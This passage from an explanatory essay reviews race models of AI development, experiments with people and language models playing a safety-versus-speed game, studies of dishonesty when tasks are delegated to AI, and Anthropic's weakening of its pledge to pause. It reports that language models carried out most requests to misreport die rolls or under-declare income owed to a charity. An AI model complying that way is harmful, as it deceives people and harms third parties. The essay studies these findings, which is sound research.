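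Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms never pass this threshold if each can see at once when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the race never ends earlier than it would for a firm whose rival stayed at its starting level. Competition can therefore lead firms to develop the technology further than they would alone, but not past the threshold.

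That limit may disappear if a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and is still exposed to the danger the other creates. If the delay is long enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. With shorter delays the firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. They can therefore overshoot the threshold while they wait, though by less as the delay shortens.

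In the paper's numerical example, endless racing requires news to be delayed by more than 15 periods on average, even though the hazard is so high that disaster would strike after one period on average. Slow news is therefore a weak explanation of endless racing in that example.

Distrust is a better explanation for why firms might race to disaster. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stopped would probably fall behind and then share in the disaster anyway. At an intermediate level of trust, both firms may stop together if each expects the other to, but they may also race for ever, because neither would stop first otherwise. If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so two firms that are willing to stop are much less likely to race to the end, and they can still stop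 together at the start.

With an average delay of two periods and the paper's other numbers, trust counts as low if a firm thinks the chance that its rival is sensible is below about 9 per cent, and high if it thinks the chance is above about 17 per cent. Both figures are small because the hazard in the example is extreme. If racing were less dangerous, a firm would need much more trust in its rival before stopping.

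Faster news can even do harm in this version. If trust is about 8 per cent, the firms can agree to stop together as long as the average delay is more than about 2.3 periods. With a shorter delay, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 of a period. An inspection scheme that shortened a long delay to somewhere between these two thresholds could therefore leave two very distrustful firms worse off.

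The firm that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy", could be run by sane people who sincerely believe the danger is tiny. Optimists are more likely to end up running a dangerous project, so a rival would be right to worry about facing such a firm.

### Slowing down without stopping

Few people in the industry are asking for a permanent halt to AI development. In July 2026, staff from several AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back the tools the world would need to "pace" AI development, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

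Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied whether two firms could pace themselves without a government's help. The firms can speed up, slow down, pause and restart. Safety, which covers both research and the readiness of institutions, improves steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. The firms face no danger as long as the leading AI model stays within the limit that safety allows. Beyond that limit, both face a hazard, and pausing removes it only once safety catches up.

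Whether the firms race depends on how much profit they would lose by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If both firms slow down to match safety, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps lowering its profit at the full rate.

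With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, slowing down costs each firm 0.5 if both do it and costs a firm 1 if it does so alone. The firms compare these costs with the hazard, adjusted for how it would rise during a race:

| Hazard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race, because even a joint slowdown costs more than the danger it removes |
| 0.5 to 1 | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
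| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did |

In the middle row, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects its rival to race. Faster progress on safety reduces what a firm loses by slowing down, which makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms that would have raced at a hazard of 0.3 now pace instead.

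The last row is encouraging because greater danger produces more restraint, but this holds only if the firms know how large the hazard is and slow down in time. If the leading firm is already far beyond what safety allows, a firm following the pacing strategy will keep racing, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only what a company had some months earlier. During this lag, a company can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps even if its rival then starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is very low, pacing fails however short the lag is. When the hazard is in a middle range and its ceiling is low enough, pacing can survive only up to a certain lag. When the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any lag.

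This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge made a race more dangerous, because their teams learn how capable everyone is and then make a single choice, to which rivals cannot respond. In the 2026 models, firms learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond, and the fear of that response gives each firm a reason to act safely. Publishing a company's latest test scores could therefore make a race more dangerous, while letting rivals verify that the company has slowed down could make it safer.

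### How much faster, and for which reason?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the gap between racing and a common rule that limits every developer's speed or risk. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each puts 5 per cent into safety and uses the rest to serve customers. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Otherwise one of them wins a prize, such as market leadership, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chances. A developer that finished a year ahead of two tied rivals would win 55 per cent of the time.

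In this model, another month of delay usually lowers the danger because safety research has more time to build up. A developer accepts the delay only if it lowers the danger enough to be worth the wait, and Gan calls this required reduction a hurdle. Under a common rule, the hurdle is a reduction in cumulative hazard of 0.25 per cent for each month of delay, which makes up for the developers' impatience to be paid. A developer with no rivals would have the same hurdle.

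For each of three racing developers, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent, 33 times as high. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that. Another 0.5 points come from an externality, because each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, because a developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

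The next table shows what happens when each of the two forces is present or absent. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| What pushes developers to hurry | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
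| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to just under 6. How much of that drop is due to the contest and how much to the externality depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest accounts for 91 per cent of the drop if it happens first, but only 39 per cent if the externality has already been removed, an average of 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed were three times as large.

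These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capabilities, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The speed of the race was therefore an assumption, and much of the contest's importance follows from it.

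When Gan lowered the danger of a full-speed takeoff to 25 per cent, a common rule cut it to 3.8 per cent and the contest's average share of the gap fell to 44 per cent. If the danger at full speed were below about 12 per cent, impatience and the externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although the survey questions are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff. The contest's importance is therefore less certain than the general result that developers who each bear part of the danger go faster than they would under a common rule.

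The common rule in the last row isn't a realistic policy either. It cuts capability research almost to nothing for more than five years. If the rule could delay AI by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent. Gan's rule also maximises only the developers' joint payoff, so it leaves out the lives and property of everyone else and what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner.

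In Gan's scenario, one developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one developer slows to the speed the rule would set, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. This supports Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would not have made the world safe, but not the stronger claim that stopping alone is useless.

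Open publication could in theory do as much as a common rule. If every developer immediately published its findings on capabilities, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up the whole industry, so each would have to weigh the full danger against its own gain. But Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies now keep private some research they might once have shared. Gan's result also leaves out foreign developers, who would read the publications too.

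### How many developers, and how rich?

When mistakes can kill bystanders, more competition may bring more danger as well as lower prices and better products. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the race is faster and disaster is more likely.

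Their most surprising result is that firms keep racing to AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected value. The expected value is negative above a critical number of firms because the chance of disaster is so high. Dziuda explained why firms keep racing to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that drops out still suffers in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

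That reasoning depends on whether a firm can influence its rivals. If they will continue regardless, a firm that leaves the race gives up the prize while much of the danger remains. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that slows down can get its rival to slow down too, so great danger leads to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that if a firm credibly promises to go slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond only partly, and if the prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up.

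Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make a disaster more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with two or three firms.

Gan also calculates that the risk rises with more developers. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Those figures assume that adding a developer increases the danger only by making the others hurry. If each new developer also adds a danger of its own, developers may each spend a smaller share of their computing power on capabilities, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Neither paper measured what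 happened when a real developer entered or left the industry.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these results depend on a large prize for arriving early. In Gan's scenario, the prize makes up half of everything the developers have at stake. Cutting that share to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and making early arrival half as decisive has the same effect. A small lead is worth little if customers can switch to a better model a few months later, but almost everything if the first developer to automate AI research pulls permanently ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated research automation as something they cannot leave to rivals, which suggests that they take the possibility of a permanent lead seriously. They may be wrong, but a company that mistakenly expects a large prize will race just as hard as if the prize were real.

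Another assumption in the models is that safety work slows developers down. Sometimes it does, as when a company delays a launch to finish its tests. But some safety work also makes money, because customers pay for AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Competing developers are likely to keep doing that work and to cut mainly the precautions that customers cannot see or would not pay for, such as tests for dangers that have not yet appeared.

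Requiring more safety work may help less than expected, because developers can respond by going faster. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in Gan's model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

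Perhaps the most important assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's models is that a disaster ruins every firm. This is reasonable for human extinction, but after a smaller catastrophe developers might lose some customers and face lawsuits yet stay in business. Firms in the models slow down because they would all be ruined, so without that assumption even a very high hazard might not restrain them. If a disaster destroyed only the company responsible, that company would have a stronger reason to be careful, but its rivals would lose little and might even gain customers.

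It also matters whether the danger ends when development does. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops still faces the danger it has already created. The firm's decision then depends on how much continuing would add to the risk, since it faces the present risk either way. A severe but constant danger therefore wouldn't stop the race. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage would lengthen the race, because firms that expect to be ruined soon have less to lose.

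Finally, these models assume that everyone, apart from the possible "crazy" firm, agrees on how dangerous AI is, but real executives disagree. If one company puts the danger in the top row of the table on pacing and its rival puts it in the bottom row, the first will race while the second asks for restraint, and each may think the other foolish or dishonest. Better evidence about the danger could help here, whereas better monitoring could not. Experiments can test another assumption, that people respond to such incentives as the equations predict.

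### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race between nations could be dangerous even if no such race existed. A government that believes it is in a race may rush its programme, dismiss safety rules as a handicap and stop talking to the supposed opponent. When the other government notices, it has good reason to do the same.

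Race talk can increase enmity, which in the formal model's two-team example raised the risk from 30 to 52 per cent when each team knew both teams' capabilities. It can also reduce trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, a fall from intermediate to low trust removes the possibility of stopping together, even though the technology and both sides' true intentions are unchanged. Others may also come to believe that the winner takes everything if leaders keep saying so.

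Talk of an AI race is common in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a programme to reach AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has also called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. At Davos, Amodei gave "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology" as his reason for not slowing down, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026).

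Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears by racing first, but American restraint might let China take the lead if they are wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are right, because governments hide their most advanced programmes and, as the paper notes, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

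Several features of the US-China case do match the models. Each side may think the prize is enormous, neither can easily see what the other is building, and trust is low. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the same puzzle as the models of companies. Under standard investment theory, someone facing great uncertainty should wait, yet both countries are spending faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a rush to move first.

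But competition between states is in some ways more dangerous than competition between firms. A nuclear power that falls behind may consider war, a danger that none of the company models includes. Rendall and colleagues raise the same worry about nuclear deterrence as Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to fire in a crisis.

Other differences weaken the argument for racing. A state might not keep its lead for long, because the other side could steal the technology or find countermeasures. Neither government fully controls how fast AI develops in its own country. All three developers in Gan's scenario are domestic, so they would race each other even if China had no AI industry. Competition with China can explain why an American government hesitates to impose a common rule, but not all of the hurry among American companies.

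A developer with a comfortable lead also has little reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. By that reasoning, an American official who believed the United States was well ahead of China would think there was time for precautions.

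## What do people do when they are put in such a race?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the formal models into a game and paid members of the public to play it online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, each playing against one anonymous rival. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

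The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development also paid slightly more in each round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

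The table gives a player's expected points in a race of average length, which is nine rounds, using the paper's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a 10 per cent maximum, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. With either of the higher maximums, a player who had to pick one of these two strategies would face a trust dilemma, in which each player does better by matching the rival and both earn far more if both stay Safe. But players could also mix their moves. Someone who chose Unsafe in one round and Safe in the other eight would beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even at the 90 per cent maximum. So a player who wanted to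 stay Safe had to worry even about a rival who chose Safe in almost every round.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that each person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

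Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this is significantly more than in the other two groups, but the difference is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. People may respond to differences in risk that are large enough, but the groups also differed in nationality. The 10 per cent group was 69 per cent South African, while the 60 per cent group was 23 per cent South African.

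### Does falling behind make people reckless?

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices. Exploratory analysis like this is useful for finding ideas, but it is more likely than a registered test to turn up a coincidence.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the log-odds coefficient on the rival's previous move is 0.607, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were e^0.607, or about 1.8, times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent. The 1.8 ratio applies to a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race. In simpler regressions, the ratio was 2.3 or 2.4.

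The preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a weaker result. The ratio falls to about 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that played more riskily throughout, rather than from people responding to the last move.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the most complete regression, the effect of being ahead depends on what both players did in the previous round. The next table converts the published coefficients into odds.

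| Moves in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Only the top row fits the title well, and its result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant (p = 0.11) if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. Two simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of race position for all four situations, give the opposite sign, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Neither of those results is significant at the 5 per cent level.

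The effect of falling behind is hard to isolate because Unsafe moves carry players forward. The players in front will therefore include many who simply like Unsafe moves, which could hide a real fear of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the regressions as cause and effect, so "drives" is too strong a word. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model that a leader's safety rises with its lead.

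The game also leaves out harm to other people, the central feature of a catastrophe, because a setback could hurt only a winner. With the 90 per cent maximum, a player facing an Unsafe rival could do well by staying half a step behind, but a company could not escape human extinction by finishing second. The experiment can therefore show how people trade their own safety for speed, but it doesn't directly test whether they would put strangers at risk. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2, or less careful because someone else would bear the loss.

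### Language models in the same game

Companies increasingly let AI agents make decisions for them, so the players in a real race may not all be human. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with the same model running both companies in each race. The group, which includes Fernández Domingos and Han, compared the models with the participants in their experiment.

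| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Rise when told to be risk-seeking instead of cautious |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 51 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 61 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 98 points |
| Humans | 56% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 63 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | not tested |

The last column comes from a separate set of races in which one sentence of the prompt described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by at least 50 percentage points in every model that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Among the human players, the average rate of Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 per cent whichever of six gambles they had picked beforehand. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person's taste in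 gambles is a trait and the description given to the model is an instruction. The models' response to the description is still relevant, because companies give their agents instructions.

The models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. The humans played all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. It responded to risk far more sharply than people did. If competing firms handed such decisions to the same model, they might all be cautious or all be reckless. The study did not test what happens when a cautious model meets a reckless one, because each model played against itself.

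These percentages are weak evidence of how safely the models would run a company. Five of the seven were small, cheap versions, and a model may prefer a button marked "Safe" because of the word. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail only in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. They also tested that model with the letters P and Q in place of the words Safe and Unsafe. Changing the story around the game then changed the model's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical.

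Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. The formal models usually predict more danger as the number of companies grows, but neither language model chose Unsafe steadily more often. GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. This is weak evidence either way, because adding companies also changed the payoffs, and each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races.

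### Handing the act to a machine

An agent could also change what its owner is willing to ask for. People often avoid cheating because they do not want to think of themselves as cheats, but giving a machine a vague order may let them cheat without seeing themselves that way. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in 13 experiments.

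In the first two main studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher rolls than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how the participant gave instructions | Honest participants |
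|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | 95% |
| Program, with a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Program, trained on a set of examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| Program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. To cheat by writing rules, participants had to state that a roll of one should count as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit without specifying how the program should get it. Köbis and colleagues counted only people who turned the dial fully to accuracy as honest, which may understate honesty with the dial, but their conclusions held when they analysed the reported numbers instead. In the second study, participants could choose whether to delegate at all. About half did, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study.

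An executive who gives an AI agent a revenue target without asking how it will meet the target is in much the same position as someone turning the dial. This route to harm differs from a knowing gamble or deliberate malice because the person giving the order can avoid learning what it involves.

In the next study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for clearly more from machines than from people. But the machines were much more likely to comply. When a participant asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they stood to earn more by obeying.

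In the last main study, cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, participants intended a machine to report 83 per cent of their income and a human agent to report 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. The machines complied less often than in the dice task but still carried out about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating.

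Köbis and colleagues tried several warnings to make the models refuse. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on the three newer models in the die task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message. A developer would have to write a similar ban for every kind of wrongdoing it could foresee. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The findings on human refusal are more likely to remain true. Many employees may refuse to carry out a firm's dishonest order, but the firm avoids that obstacle if it gives the work to obedient machines.

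Delegation does not always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people were more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where group members pay into a common fund and may all lose what they have kept if the fund falls short. One plausible reason for the difference is that the person delegating can also lose money if the group fails, whereas people who cheated in the die and tax studies lost nothing. Delegation can also weaken generosity when the agents are human. In an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which the paper cites, people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to pick the agents who would give the least away.

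### Role-playing exercises

Laboratory games are simple enough to measure, but they leave out governments, spies and public opinion, which role-playing exercises can include. In one of the best known, Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as AI grows more powerful, and facilitators decide what follows from the players' moves. Over four years and 43 games, the facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the situation. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep, and the theft of AI technology or a sudden crisis could overturn their plans.

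RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on a larger scale. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 sessions over about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios about AGI. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part, for more than 1,400 player hours in total. Each session lasted two hours, so the average session had about 13 players.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one RAND scenario, the participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, one that bypassed the government's usual procedures. The race models also make the size of the prize for arriving first one of the main causes of haste, and here people with policy experience reasoned in the same way. Their beliefs may not have caused their advice, however, because someone who already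 favours a hard line may be readier to believe that the winner takes all.

Some exercises recruit the officials who might face a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members in a simulated AI emergency. Unlike online volunteers, these players know how a ministry works and what a minister can order.

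Even so, we cannot learn from role-playing exercises how often a race would lead to disaster. The designers choose the starting crisis and the facilitators decide what each move achieves, so a game about racing will tend to produce races. Players in a session also influence one another, so 43 games provide at most 43 independent observations, however many people attended. When the facilitators report what recurred, they rely partly on their own judgment of what was worth noticing. A designer could learn more about causes by running the same scenario many times and changing one thing, such as whether rivals can inspect each other's laboratories. Without such comparisons, the exercises are most useful for finding possibilities that a simple model omits, such as one side secretly breaking an agreement that both signed.

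### What a £2 prize can show about executives

Participants in the race experiment could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and the die-rollers could earn at most 60 cents. The stakes were small, but Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory. The race experiment is also some evidence that a contest can become risky without unusually greedy people. The volunteers, whose average age was 28, had little to gain but chose Unsafe more than half the time, and their taste for gambling did not explain who did so.

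These effects are unlikely to be the same size at a trillion-dollar company. Larger stakes raise both the prize and the possible loss, so they could make an executive bolder or more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han also recruited their participants through a general website for research volunteers, so their sample lacks the self-selection that favours optimists at the head of AI companies.

Anonymity could bias the results in either direction. The players would never knowingly meet again, and nobody outside the game would learn what they had done. An executive who cuts corners may face a board, a lawsuit or a hostile press, and that prospect encourages care. But investors and reporters also see when a company falls behind, and that may hurt more than losing a game to a stranger.

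Unlike Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, the players also could not talk to each other, and a promise can matter a great deal in a trust dilemma. An experiment could test how much difference this makes by letting half of the pairs exchange messages before each round and giving some of those pairs a way to check whether each player had kept their promise.

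## Have AI companies traded safety for speed or money?

AI companies leave a public record. They publish and revise safety rules, their employees talk to reporters, and their accounts show how much money they need. Much of that record looks bad but proves little, so it helps to set a test before examining it. A case counts as trading safety for speed or money if a company dropped, shortened or overruled a safety measure, and documents or insiders tie the decision to rivals or cost.

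The test depends on motive because safety rules also change for ordinary reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its main security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it put that standard into force the same month. Anthropic (2026), in its list of policy versions, calls the change a minor revision and mentions neither rivals nor cost, so the case doesn't count, though the timing might suggest that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not meet it in time. The test will miss any trade whose motive stayed private. It can also include decisions that did no harm, since a cheaper precaution may work as well as the one it replaced.

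### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued its first one in September 2023. The framework sorted models into levels of danger, modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for germs, and higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic planned to test a model every time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give warning before a model reached the danger point, so that training could continue during testing.

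If a model reached a new level before the protections were ready, training would stop. Anthropic (2023) also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such rules, calls the pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The next table compares three versions of the policy.

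| Version | If safeguards fall behind | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | This is no excuse, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| May 2025 | Anthropic pauses training until the required security is in place | Anthropic might lower its own requirements |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the risks and its reasons for going ahead | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious rivals have strong safeguards |

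Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because another company had one. By May 2025, Anthropic had partly accepted that excuse in a different footnote. It reasoned that if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable protection, any risk Anthropic added would be small, so it might relax its requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The pledge had therefore become conditional on rivals' behavior at least nine months before Anthropic removed it.

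Anthropic's reasons for removing it included "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to a company statement quoted by Firstpost. In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) puts more weight on practical problems with the policy. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections Anthropic had planned for later models. RAND had described the highest security standard, meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

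Anthropic traded safety for speed or money in this case, because it dropped a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. The commitment covered future models. Anthropic kept the safeguards on its existing models and described the cost of those safeguards as reasonable.

The broken promise still matters because a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive. Semafor quotes a board member who defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to get free. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

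The two remaining promises to delay resemble behaviour in the race models. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it kept a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team also becomes safer as its lead grows. The second promise is a form of conditional restraint, which can solve a trust dilemma. If every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good. A single reckless or secretive competitor would release it from this promise.

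Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange for the weaker pledge, and now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If risks from rivals are a major part of its case for going ahead, the board and a separate trust must both approve the report. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but so is any company, whether or not it has made a pledge.

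### OpenAI's clause about rivals

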